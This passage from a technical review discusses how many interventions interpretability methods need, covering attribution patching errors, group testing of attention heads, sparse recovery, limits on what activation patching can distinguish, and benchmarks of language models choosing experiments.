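Kramár and colleagues then patch the components with the largest estimates, one by one, to measure their true effects. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, this method found the most important components in fewer passes than patching components in blocks or random subsets. It reveals when the gradient has overestimated a component's effect, but it misses important components whose estimates are too low for them to be patched.

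### Where the gradient misleads

Attention weights often cause such misses. If the other tokens' scores stay fixed, the weight a head gives one token is an S-shaped function of that token's score s, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), with s measured relative to the other tokens. Suppose s is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the altered one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all the heads together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

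A component can also affect the output along several paths that nearly cancel. If a direct path adds 1 and an indirect path subtracts 0.9, the total effect is 0.1. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 11% puts the total at 0.001, a hundredth of its true value. To catch such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, so that some of the cancelling paths drop out.

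Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error more generally:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here Δ is the true effect, and the Hessian H describes how the gradient changes with the activation. Most of this curvature comes from the layers after the component. Across three model families, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature made them worse.

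Zhang and Wang instead compute the second-order term for the whole network, using an extra backward pass known as a Hessian-vector product. They flag a component as unreliable if this term is large compared with the first-order estimate. In the attention example, the correction would raise the predicted drop only from 0.02 to 0.10, while the true drop is 0.88. Dividing the change into five equal steps and taking the slope at the middle of each predicts a drop of 0.89. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version of their correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

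However, the correction needs an extra backward pass for each component, while patching a component directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. The correction therefore seems to offer little to an experimenter who can patch.

### Why five heads among 144 need 29 queries

Without gradients, an experimenter can still avoid 144 separate patches by patching many heads in one forward pass. Suppose exactly five heads matter and a query on a group returns a yes if the group contains at least one of them. The number of possible sets of five is

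144! / (5! · 139!) = 481,008,528

This number is between 2²⁸ (about 268 million) and 2²⁹ (about 537 million), so the counting bound is 29 queries. The bound is the same if anywhere from zero to five heads could be relevant.

Computer scientists call this problem group testing, and binary search comes fairly close to the bound. The experimenter tests half of the heads, keeps a half that must contain a relevant head, and repeats until one head is left. Each search takes at most 8 queries, so finding all five takes at most 40. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020), which uses group tests to find the causes of software failures, gives the general limit as D log N for D relevant items among N.

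The first query in that search yields little information on average, because a group of 72 heads contains at least one of the five relevant heads 97% of the time. A group of 18 has an almost even chance of containing at least one, so testing it has an EIG of almost exactly 1 bit. Patching a single head has an EIG of only 0.22 bits, because the answer is nearly always no.

Group testing saves much less when many heads matter. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) used activation patching to find the heads that explain 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task. The ordinary model needed 61 heads, while a version trained to have sparse attention needed 9. Identifying 9 heads among 144 takes at least 46 yes-or-no queries. Identifying 61 takes at least 138, which is close to the 144 needed to patch every head separately.

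### Backup heads and cancelling effects

The bound of 29 assumes that a group responds whenever it contains a relevant head, whatever else is in the group. Real heads can badly violate this assumption. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) studied three types of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had linked to the task about Mary and John. The primary heads promote the correct name, and the backup heads do the same when the primary ones are weakened. The negative heads suppress a name that other heads have already copied.

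Erramilli removed each group by replacing its outputs with their averages, then measured the change in the model's preference for the correct name. In the last column of the table, "yes" means the preference changed by at least 0.5 in either direction.

| Heads removed | Change in preference | Change if effects simply added up | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary | −0.46 | | no |
| 8 backup | −0.35 | | no |
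| primary and backup | −1.87 | −0.81 | yes |
| 2 negative | +2.27 | | yes |
| primary and negative | +0.14 | +1.97 | no |

The first three rows use one prompt template. The last two are averages over eight versions of the prompt. In those versions, removing the primary heads alone changed the preference by −0.30.

Testing the 11 primary and backup heads together gives a yes, but testing either group alone does not, so a binary search that splits them this way finds nothing in either half. Testing the negative heads alone, by contrast, gives a clear yes, but adding the primary heads changes the result to a no, and the experimenter would wrongly rule out all five heads.

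Patching heads one at a time can miss a head's effect when other heads act as backups. In Mistral-7B, sets of four heads share some of their computations, and *A Implies B* (2024) found a set with a strong effect that patching single heads had not revealed. The other heads in the set can apparently compensate for the patched one. Fariha and colleagues exclude from their method any causes that can stand in for each other.

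The check that Kramár and colleagues propose for missed components also assumes that effects roughly add up. They patch random subsets of the components with low estimates, then compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with the average for those that don't. Under that assumption, the comparison gives a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

### Mechanistic Tomography: many effects in one response

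Erramilli's main proposal is to use the size of each response rather than a yes or no, and to treat it as a weighted sum of unknown effects:

ỹ = Ax + w

Each row of A lists how strongly one query changes each component. The list x contains the components' effects, ỹ contains the responses, and w is the error. For example, if a query changes only heads 2 and 5, the response is a₂x₂ + a₅x₅ plus an error. Separating the two effects requires at least one more query that changes the heads in a different proportion.

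The size of the intervention, ε, affects the error. Erramilli divides each response by ε and proves that the error is then at most

(L/2) · ε · s² + τ/ε + ν

where L limits the curvature, s is the distance the query moves the activations when ε is 1, τ is measurement error that exists before the division, and ν is the remaining sampling error. A large intervention increases the first term and a small one increases the second. The bound is lowest at ε = √(2τ/L)/s. Erramilli doesn't estimate L or τ for a real model, so the formula explains the trade-off but doesn't yet provide a setting to use.

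Sparse recovery needs fewer queries because it assumes that only a few effects are large. With 12 equations and 32 unknowns, infinitely many lists of effects fit the responses, but usually very few of those lists are mostly zeros, and sparse recovery looks for one of them. If k of n effects are large and the queries mix the components well, the number of queries needed grows roughly as k · log(n/k).

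Erramilli tested this on a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. The 32 components were the combinations of layer and token position, and four of them accounted for 98.4% of the total squared effect. Sparse recovery used 12 mixed queries to estimate the effects, and its estimates had a 0.989 correlation with the effects measured by 32 single patches. A method that didn't assume sparsity needed 32 mixed queries to predict new responses equally well. Erramilli used separate measurements to decide how many effects to keep, and counting them would reduce the saving.

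*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Each query switches off a random selection of heads and measures the model's accuracy on 100 maths problems. A regression that favours few non-zero effects then estimates each head's contribution. The table shows how much accuracy the model lost without the five highest-ranked heads.

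| Search method | Queries | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Each head separately, repeated after each choice | 5,120 | 55.4 |
| Each head separately, once | 1,024 | 47.9 |
| Random mixtures | 100 | 48.4 |

The last result was somewhat lucky, since three runs with 100 queries averaged 40.6 points. The method also often ranked different heads highest than single knockouts did. On average, it found a third of the top five heads from single knockouts with 100 queries, and about half with 300. Bair and colleagues say this is because two heads cause most of the loss and the others matter little. But with 100 queries, the method found on average only one of the top two.

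### Calibrating gradients and finding interactions

When gradients are available, attribution patching can estimate all the effects in x, and real interventions can then correct the estimates. In Erramilli's small transformer, the gradient estimates explained 82% of the variation in responses to large interventions. These interventions had consistently smaller effects than the gradients predicted, so multiplying every estimate by the same fitted factor raised the figure to 96%, close to the 97% that sparse recovery reached. Eight real interventions were enough to reach about 95%.

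Rescaling can't help when two components matter only in combination. Suppose the response depends on the product a₁a₂ but not on a₁ or a₂ alone. Each component's gradient is zero, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it zero. Erramilli therefore adds an unknown effect for every pair. With 64 components, this gives 64 single effects and 2,016 pair effects.

In an artificial system where only four of those 2,080 effects were non-zero, sparse recovery found the interacting pairs and predicted new responses well with 64 to 72 queries, compared with the 2,016 needed to test every pair separately. Combining the gradient with Hessian-vector products took only 12 to 24 of these products. However, the artificial response was exactly quadratic, so the curvature at one point determined the curvature everywhere, which isn't true of a real transformer.

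In GPT-2 small, Erramilli measured 240 mixtures of the 13 primary, backup and negative heads. A model without interactions explained 75% of the variation in responses. Adding the interaction between primary and negative heads raised this to 89%, while adding the one between primary and backup heads raised it only to 77%. The backup effect is large when both groups are completely absent, but few mixtures came close to that. By contrast, a model without interactions already explained 98% of the variation in a measure of refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, and adding pairwise interactions did not detectably improve the fit.

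The 13 heads in GPT-2 small came from earlier research, so the experiment doesn't show how many queries it takes to find them among the model's 144 heads. The savings also depend on the choice of components. Erramilli examined a small transformer that detects an A followed by a B. If the list of components includes the finished detector, its effect alone explains the response. If the list includes only the current and previous letters, their individual effects explain about half of the variation, so a pair effect is needed.

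### Bounds for causal models and the value of known wiring

Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions*, study how many interventions it takes to learn how the variables in a causal model affect one another. They assume that the experimenter knows which variables can directly affect which others, but not how. For n variables, a number of interventions proportional to log n is enough if each variable has few direct causes and hidden common causes link only small groups of variables. One intervention may fix the values of many variables at once.

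They also prove that some graphs require a number of interventions proportional to log n even if the experimenter chooses each one based on earlier results, so adaptive choice doesn't improve the growth rate in the worst case. A logarithm can arise because separating the direct effect of X on Y from the rest requires an intervention that fixes X and leaves Y free. In m interventions, each variable has one of 2^m patterns of being fixed or free. If two variables have the same pattern, no intervention fixes one and leaves the other free. Giving 144 variables different patterns takes at least 8 interventions, which the experimenter can plan in advance.

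Choosing each query based on earlier results may still help on easier graphs. *Interventions, Where and How?* (2022) uses expected information gain (EIG) to choose interventions when the graph is unknown, and argues that careful choice matters most when the graph has few edges, because few interventions are informative. The method chooses both the variable and the value to set it to, since a poor value can make an intervention uninformative. In activation patching, the choice of altered prompt plays a similar role.

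A neural network avoids much of this difficulty because its wiring is known, it has no hidden causes, and the experimenter can read every activation after an intervention. For ten variables, knowing their order alone reduces the number of possible causal graphs without loops from about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ to 2⁴⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹³.

However, the figure of about log n interventions doesn't apply to neural networks, because their components have many direct causes. If variables have two possible values and no hidden causes, the lower bound of Acharya and colleagues includes a factor of 2^(d−2), where d is the largest number of direct causes. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small can read from 132 earlier heads, which would make this factor at least 2¹³⁰. That bound is for learning the effects of every possible intervention, though, and finding a few heads behind one behaviour is a much smaller task,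 closer to group testing.

Knowing the order of events can reduce the number of group tests further. Fariha and colleagues give an example with 11 events that might have caused a program to fail, three of which form the chain that leads to the failure. Their method suppresses some events and records which others still occur. In one query, suppressing an event also prevented a later one, but the program still failed, so the method ruled out both. It found the chain in 8 queries instead of 11.

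An agent could do the same in a neural network by reading later activations after each patch. Suppose patching one head also changes a later head's activation to its value on the altered prompt. If the output stays the same, that one query can rule out both heads, unless a backup head has compensated.

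## Hypotheses that no number of queries can separate

The counts so far assumed that any two hypotheses predict different responses to at least one query. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give every response the same probability for every query the agent is permitted to make:

p(y|h₁, q) = p(y|h₂, q) for every permitted query q and every response y

When h₁ and h₂ assign the same probability to every response, each response adds ln 1 = 0 to the log odds. An agent that starts out thinking h₁ is three times as likely as h₂ will still think so after a million queries. Once only these two remain, every query has an EIG of zero. The agent can at best find the right group of equivalent hypotheses. For example, if eight equally likely hypotheses form four equivalent pairs, queries can remove at most 2 of the 3 bits of uncertainty.

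Whether two explanations are equivalent depends on which queries the agent may make. If the agent could only have shown MAIA's neuron formal portraits, chins and neckties would have been equivalent explanations.

### Two neurons with the same activations

Sometimes no input can separate two explanations, but an intervention can. Suppose neurons u and v both have an activation of 1 on French text and 0 on all other text, and the model continues in French whenever some later value y is 1. The value y might depend on u, on v, on both, or only on a third component. In every case, an agent that only reads activations sees u = v = y = 1 on French text and u = v = y = 0 on other text.

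The table shows the value of y when the agent switches neurons off on French text or on in English text.

| What makes y equal 1 | French, u off | French, v off | French, both off | English, u on | English, v on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| either u or v | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a third component | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two queries in the last two columns are enough to distinguish all four explanations, which matches the counting bound. But if the agent can only switch off one neuron at a time, no number of queries can distinguish "either u or v" from "a third component". The backup heads in GPT-2 small cause the same problem.

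### Which states a patch can reach

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) work out which hypotheses patching can separate when one attention head, A, feeds another, B. They summarise the heads' outputs as two numbers, a and b. A hypothesis is a formula that uses a and b to predict the model's score, such as its preference for "Mary" over "John".

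Suppose B's output normally follows a straight line, b = ma + c. When the experimenter patches A, B recomputes its output, so a and b move along that line. When the experimenter patches B, a keeps its original value a₀. Patching one head at a time therefore reaches only two lines in the plane of possible values, and this product is zero on both:

g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

Adding any multiple of g to a hypothesis does not change its predictions for single patches. For example, suppose b = a and both outputs start at 0. The table compares two hypotheses, one in which the two effects simply add up and one that includes g.

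| Query | a | b | a + b | a + b + a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A to 1, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A to 1, hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch A to 1 and B to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The formulas give the same result for every patch of a single head, whatever value the experimenter chooses. But they differ on whether B's effect depends on A, which matters to anyone who measures heads separately and then combines the results into a circuit.

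Kadu and colleagues call the set of undetectable differences the blind space. It depends only on the values of a and b that the queries reach and on the formulas under consideration, so a researcher can work it out before looking at any scores. Holding B fixed while patching A changes the blind space without removing it. With this design, a researcher can detect the g term in the table but can't distinguish a + b from a + b + ab, although ordinary patching can distinguish them.

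What can go undetected also depends on the connection between the heads. With a linear connection, even a product of two variables can be undetectable. With the normalisation steps that transformers use, only polynomials of degree five or more can be undetectable, and with a softmax or a gate, no polynomial can.

On straight-line connections, the problem grows with the number of heads. With two heads, a cubic polynomial has 10 coefficients, and single patches can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30% of the dimensions undetermined. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and single patches determine 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% of the dimensions undetermined. Running more single patches doesn't help, but 56 well-chosen patches of several heads at once could determine every coefficient if the responses had no noise.

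These proofs cover idealised connections with one number per head. In real models, the recomputed values scatter around the line, so single patches provide some evidence about g. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In every run, single patches could in principle separate all cubic formulas. But in 171 runs, the mean square of g was more than ten times larger on joint patches than on single ones. With the same amount of noise, detecting such an interaction would therefore take over ten times as many readings with single patches as with joint ones.

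A more direct test combines four scores. Let Y(u, v) be the model's score when the experimenter sets A's output to u and B's to v, with 0 standing for a head's original output:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. For u = v = 1 in the example above, T is 0 under the additive formula and 1 under the other. Single patching generally doesn't measure Y(u, v) or Y(u, 0), so the test takes two extra queries for each pair of values.

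Kadu and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small with the task about Mary and John. In that circuit, S-Inhibition heads steer Name Mover heads away from the repeated name, and the Name Movers copy the other name to the output. In the median run, T had a root mean square of 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect, although its largest value in a run was typically 17.4%, so the Name Mover's effect stayed nearly the same when an S-Inhibition head changed. When they repeated the test with 24 new prompts, the results again met the size limits they had set in advance.

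Single patches could not have established this. A cubic formula fitted to single-patch data predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits (the units of the model's score), while guessing zero gave an error of 0.010. The test forces the Name Mover's output, so it doesn't measure how S-Inhibition heads change what the Name Mover writes. Near-additivity also doesn't extend to the whole circuit, as the backup heads show.

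### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Searches for whole circuits can also return several answers that pass the same test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC 75 times on one copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. They drew three samples of words from each of four frequency bands, ranging from fairly rare to very common, and three from a mixture of all four. They repeated this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

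In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 36.6%, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit. Two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5%. New words from the same band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as a new band did, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

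Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are variants of one mechanism. When they added the edges found for only one band to the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy on the other conditions improved by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuits. They also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands. In the same four models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as for swaps within a band.

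These tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt, or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, switching off components confirmed that the rules relied on different parts. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. On subject-verb agreement, a second natural-language task, edges specific to one band again transferred well (94% to 99%).

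The copying circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two bands of rarer words scored 92.1% on the two bands of more common words, while circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Their method keeps or cuts each edge at all token positions at once, so it could miss mechanisms that use the same edges at different positions.

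An agent can cut an edge that only one of the 75 circuits contains and measure the effect, so the circuits are not observationally equivalent in the strict sense. But many circuits can meet the same requirement, to perform the task with few edges, and then no query can show which one is "the" circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite stronger evidence from toy networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) exhaustively enumerated the possible explanations of such networks and found several circuits with no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. Queries can still establish which edges most extractions share, or whether two circuits work on each other's inputs.

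### When finitely many inputs identify a network

Queries are more likely to settle which function a network computes. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) treat every setting of a network's parameters as a hypothesis and ask how many inputs are enough to determine the function.

For networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, no finite number of inputs is always enough. Three ReLU units can produce a small triangular bump centred on c:

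ReLU(x − c + ε) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − ε)

This function is zero except within ε of c. If an agent tests x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a bump at 0.55 with ε = 0.04 gives zero every time, as does a narrower bump at the same place. An input of 0.55 would separate the two functions, so they are not observationally equivalent. But because this is the single-input problem with infinitely many inputs, some pair of bumps remains unseparated after any finite number of zeros, even if the agent chose each input based on earlier responses.

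Exact identification is possible when the activation function is analytic, which means its values on any small interval determine it everywhere. Tanh and the sigmoid are examples. Sarangi and colleagues prove that for a network with q parameters, the outputs at almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine the whole function. They also construct networks with sine activations for which some sets of 2q − 2 inputs do not determine the function, so the general bound is nearly tight.

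Reading the hidden layers considerably reduces the number of inputs needed. If the activation function is also non-polynomial and never takes the same value twice, the agent needs only one more input than the width of the widest layer, for almost every setting of the parameters. The known inputs and outputs of each layer then give a system of linear equations for its weights.

Sarangi and colleagues prove an approximate guarantee for ReLU networks whose parameters have bounded values, provided the inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution over a bounded region. With enough inputs, it is very likely that every network matching all the responses differs from the true one on at most a share ε of that distribution. For a network with L layers, the sufficient number of inputs grows as L·q·ln q when the agent reads only outputs and as q·ln q when it also reads the hidden layers.

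The table applies their formulas to a network of 1,201 parameters, with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output. The ReLU row allows a difference on 5% of inputs and a 5% chance of failure.

| Activation | Result | Inputs, reading outputs only | Inputs, reading hidden units too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | exact function | 2,403 | 101 |
| ReLU | correct on 95% of inputs | 3.8 million | 1.7 million |

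These numbers are sufficient, and fewer inputs may be enough in practice. But the approximate guarantee is weak for components that rarely fire. A network that lacks a feature active on one input in a thousand could match the original on 99.9% of inputs. To rule it out, ε would have to be below 0.001, which by itself raises the ReLU numbers more than fiftyfold.

Interpretability researchers usually have the network's weights, so they already know which function it computes. They want to know which description of how the network works is right, but several descriptions can fit the same function.

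### How assumptions change the count

A researcher can rule out some equivalent hypotheses only by making assumptions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask authors who make causal claims about networks to state the assumptions under which their evidence singles out one mechanism. They recommend that the abstract say whether the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it, and that a numbered section list the assumptions. For each core assumption, they ask for a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption is wrong, or a result that would count against it. They also recommend discussing how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

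For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: the chosen components cover all the causal paths, the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant path, and the score captures the behaviour of interest. For SAEs, one assumption is that the features are the model's own basic units. Leask and colleagues (2025), whom Lin and Liu cite, cast doubt on this assumption by finding that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one.

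Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in ten papers they had selected, though six discussed them partially. They report the same absence in 30 more papers, but the coders saw only those papers' abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had such a section. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that the requirement could produce boilerplate, and that some researchers see interpretability as engineering and think it need not meet causal standards. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should look for substantive tests, and that papers can avoid the requirement by making only descriptive claims.

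The same assumptions determine how many queries an agent needs. Suppose five heads have straight-line connections and the score is a cubic polynomial in their outputs. If the agent assumes that the heads' effects add up, the formula has 16 unknowns (one constant and three coefficients per head), which 16 well-chosen single patches can determine. Without that assumption there are 56 unknowns, and the agent needs at least 56 noise-free scores, many of them from joint patches. An agent that answers after 16 queries should therefore report that it assumed additivity, because without that assumption those 16 responses leave 40 dimensions undetermined.

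## How efficiently language models choose experiments when the answer is known

Researchers can measure how well a language model chooses queries by writing a hidden rule and letting the model experiment to find it. They then know the right answer and can sometimes estimate how many queries a good strategy needs. FIND did this in 2023 with imitation neurons. Later tests use programs, ciphers, chemical reactions and failing production systems. Their results conflict on whether models adapt their queries to earlier responses, partly because the tests differ in how much of the reasoning they leave to the model.

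### Estimated minimums and available turns

ORACLE, a benchmark by Yin and colleagues, contains 96 hidden functions of six kinds: computer programs, logic circuits, mechanical systems, ciphers, puzzles and opponents in games. In each turn, the model chooses an input and sees the response. After 10 or 20 turns, it usually has to predict the function's output for new inputs. Yin and colleagues tried 32 models and kept the 19 that scored above 80% in a qualifying test. Although the paper appeared in 2026, they ran the experiments in July and August 2025, on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

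With 10 turns, o3 ranked first on five of the six kinds of function. Its accuracy was over 70% on most of the easy functions and about 40% on most of the hard ones. For some of the functions, the table shows the estimated minimum number of queries, the number that people used, and the best model's accuracy after 10 turns.

| Hidden function | Estimated minimum | Turns people used | Best model's accuracy |
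|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher | 1 | 1 | 64% |
| Vigenère cipher, key of 6 letters | 2–3 | about 3 | 15% |
| Circuit, 8 input wires (XOR) | 6–9 | about 7 | 64% |
| Circuit, 10 input wires (addition) | 11–14 | about 12 | 24% |
| Object moving at constant speed | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Double pendulum | 6–8 | about 8 | 21% |
| Wordle with 8 letters | 2–3 | about 4 | 100% |

A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same amount, so one message containing the whole alphabet reveals the whole cipher. A Vigenère cipher shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a repeating key word. If the agent sends a long row of the letter A, the response is normally the key word, repeated. Ten turns are more than enough for either cipher, so a lack of queries can't explain the errors. It could explain errors on the addition circuit, where the estimated minimum is above 10.

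Some rows of the table seem to compare the minimum for one function with the accuracy for a whole group. The 64% accuracy for the Caesar cipher equals the best model's average over all the easy ciphers, and the two accuracies for circuits equal o3's averages over all the easy circuits and all the hard circuits.

Yin and colleagues also define an efficiency ratio:

η = T\* / T_used if the model answers every test question correctly, and 0 otherwise

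Here T\* is the estimated minimum and T_used is the number of turns the model used. If one query is enough and the model uses four, it scores 0.25. They report that people come close to 1 on easy functions, while most models are near 0 on hard ones. However, the models always explore until the last turn. With 10 turns, a model that solved the Caesar cipher could score at most 0.1, even if its first query had revealed the answer. The ratio would be more informative if models could stop when they were ready to answer.

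The human participants were university students of mathematics, physics and computer science. They solved all the easy ciphers, mechanical systems and puzzles, but on two hard programs they scored 3% with 10 turns, while the best model scored 53%. The human averages are rough because, for many groups, the students tried only two to five functions.

### Whether models use the responses

A model that adapts well should do worse when it can't see any responses until it has chosen all its queries. Yin and colleagues tested this on circuits and ciphers with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini. The models saw a response right after each query in one condition, and all ten responses at the end in the other. Accuracy was almost the same in both, which Yin and colleagues take as strong evidence that the models can't improve their strategies as they go.

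Some of the example queries were mechanical. On a circuit with eight input wires, o4-mini set all the wires to 0, then turned on each wire by itself, and used its one remaining query to turn on a pair. On a "zigzag" cipher, Gemini 2.5 Pro began with single letters and went on to short words such as "cat" and "book". Zigzag ciphers normally rearrange the letters of a message. If this one did, a single letter would come back unchanged and reveal very little. Both models scored 0% on these functions with or without immediate feedback.

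The scores may also be equal because adapting helps little on these tasks. For circuits, the strategy that Yin and colleagues recommend in their appendix is itself a fixed list. O4-mini followed it almost exactly, although they describe o4-mini's queries as inefficient. For simple substitution ciphers, one message written in advance is enough. A fairer test of adaptation would use a problem like finding the date after which a feature fires, where binary search needs far fewer queries than any fixed set.

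An instruction to reflect on earlier feedback and keep the strategy efficient didn't help consistently either. It raised o3's accuracy on easy ciphers from 26% to 33% but lowered it on hard ciphers from 15% to 3%.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, approached the question by separating the data from the act of choosing it. They worked mainly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three kinds of hidden rule:

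- 100 programs that transform lists of numbers
- 46 formal languages, such as strings with some number of As followed by the same number of Bs
- an equation from economics that determines which of two baskets of goods a consumer prefers

In the observation condition, GPT-4o saw up to 100 random examples and then described the rule. Its performance stopped improving after about 10 examples. A Bayesian program used the same examples to update probabilities over possible rules, and it kept improving. On the programs and languages, it started behind GPT-4o and then overtook it. The Bayesian program had an advantage because the true rule was always among those it could consider.

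In the intervention condition, GPT-4o started with 10 random examples and could then make up to 50 queries. This time its performance kept rising. In one language, strings had to contain equal numbers of As and Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o submitted strings with unequal numbers of As and Bs, learned that the rule excluded them, and corrected its hypothesis.

These chosen queries were not especially informative in themselves. When Geng and colleagues gave them to the Bayesian program, it did not do consistently better than with random examples. They also gave the same queries and responses to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which did worse than the copy that had chosen them. Llama-3.3-70B gained little from GPT-4o's queries and did better with its own. The benefit therefore seems to come partly from an agent testing its own hypothesis, since a query that exposes a mistake in one agent's hypothesis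 may be useless to an agent that never made the mistake.

The comparison has a weakness, since the fresh copy received the data without the analysis written alongside the choices. In another experiment by Geng and colleagues, where GPT-4o could reason once every five queries, writing such an analysis made a large difference to its scores. The scores are out of 100.

| Reasoning before the queries | Programs | Languages | Equation |
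|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 24.1 | 34.8 |
| Describe the current hypothesis | 47.6 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| Write the hypothesis as Python code | 19.2 | 22.8 | 39.9 |
| Analyse the data freely | 50.8 | 34.7 | 38.0 |

Free analysis scored best on programs and languages. Writing code more than halved the score on programs, even though the hidden rules were themselves programs. Another version of GPT-4o graded the answers on programs and languages partly on simplicity, so the scores don't measure correctness alone.

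Geng and colleagues also had people examine GPT-4o's failures in the observation condition, 20 on programs and 20 on the equation. In 17 of the program failures, GPT-4o had proposed a rule more complicated than the evidence required. In 16 of the equation failures, it had neglected evidence or drawn a vague conclusion. A well-chosen query can expose both mistakes, even though neither is a lack of data.

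### When the environment scores the hypotheses

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) comes close to testing only how well models choose experiments, because it removes most of the work of interpreting data. In each of its 200 simulated chemical systems, a catalyst helps turn a starting substance, the substrate, into a product through one of 20 known mechanisms. For example, the catalyst may first have to become active, or it may gradually stop working. With 20 equally likely mechanisms, the initial uncertainty is 4.3 bits.

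In each of five rounds, the agent chooses the initial amounts of substrate, catalyst and product. The environment simulates the reaction, takes noisy measurements at six times, and fits all 20 mechanisms to the data collected so far. The agent sees only how well each mechanism fits, not the measurements. After the fifth round, the environment counts a success if the true mechanism fits best, so the agent's own conclusion doesn't affect the score.

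The researchers compared ten models with two simple methods. The space-filling method fixes five experiments in advance and spreads them widely over the possible amounts. Bayesian optimisation starts with two space-filling experiments, then adapts by fitting a curve that predicts how uncertain the mechanism will be under each set of conditions and picking promising conditions.

| Method or model | True mechanism fits best |
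|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.0% |
| Space-filling | 46.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 43.5% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 42.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 122 systems and the space-filling method on 93, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7's lead of 11 systems could easily be due to chance. Bayesian optimisation is a weak baseline because it has to fit its curve to two to four experiments and uses no information about the mechanisms.

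A method based on expected information gain (EIG) did better than every model. After each round, it takes the best-fitting version of every mechanism and considers 100 possible experiments. It estimates each experiment's EIG by treating every mechanism in turn as the true one and simulating the result, then runs the experiment with the highest EIG. The comparison is demanding because the agents had no tools for fitting or simulation. Another method could do better still, since this one looks only one step ahead and ignores uncertainty about the reaction rates.

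Gemini 3.1 Pro may not have succeeded by reasoning about the candidates. Kuroki and colleagues removed the descriptions of the mechanisms and left only the labels M1 to M20, so the model could no longer use the descriptions to design an experiment that would separate, say, M6 from M7. Its accuracy barely changed, from 61.0% to 60.5%. Perhaps it relied on general knowledge of which conditions reveal most about a catalytic reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.0%, below that of the space-filling method, so it apparently relied more on the descriptions.

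### Four steps from evidence to experiment

Kuroki and colleagues also graded the models' written reasoning on four steps:

1. Belief update: does the agent list the mechanisms that the latest results favour?
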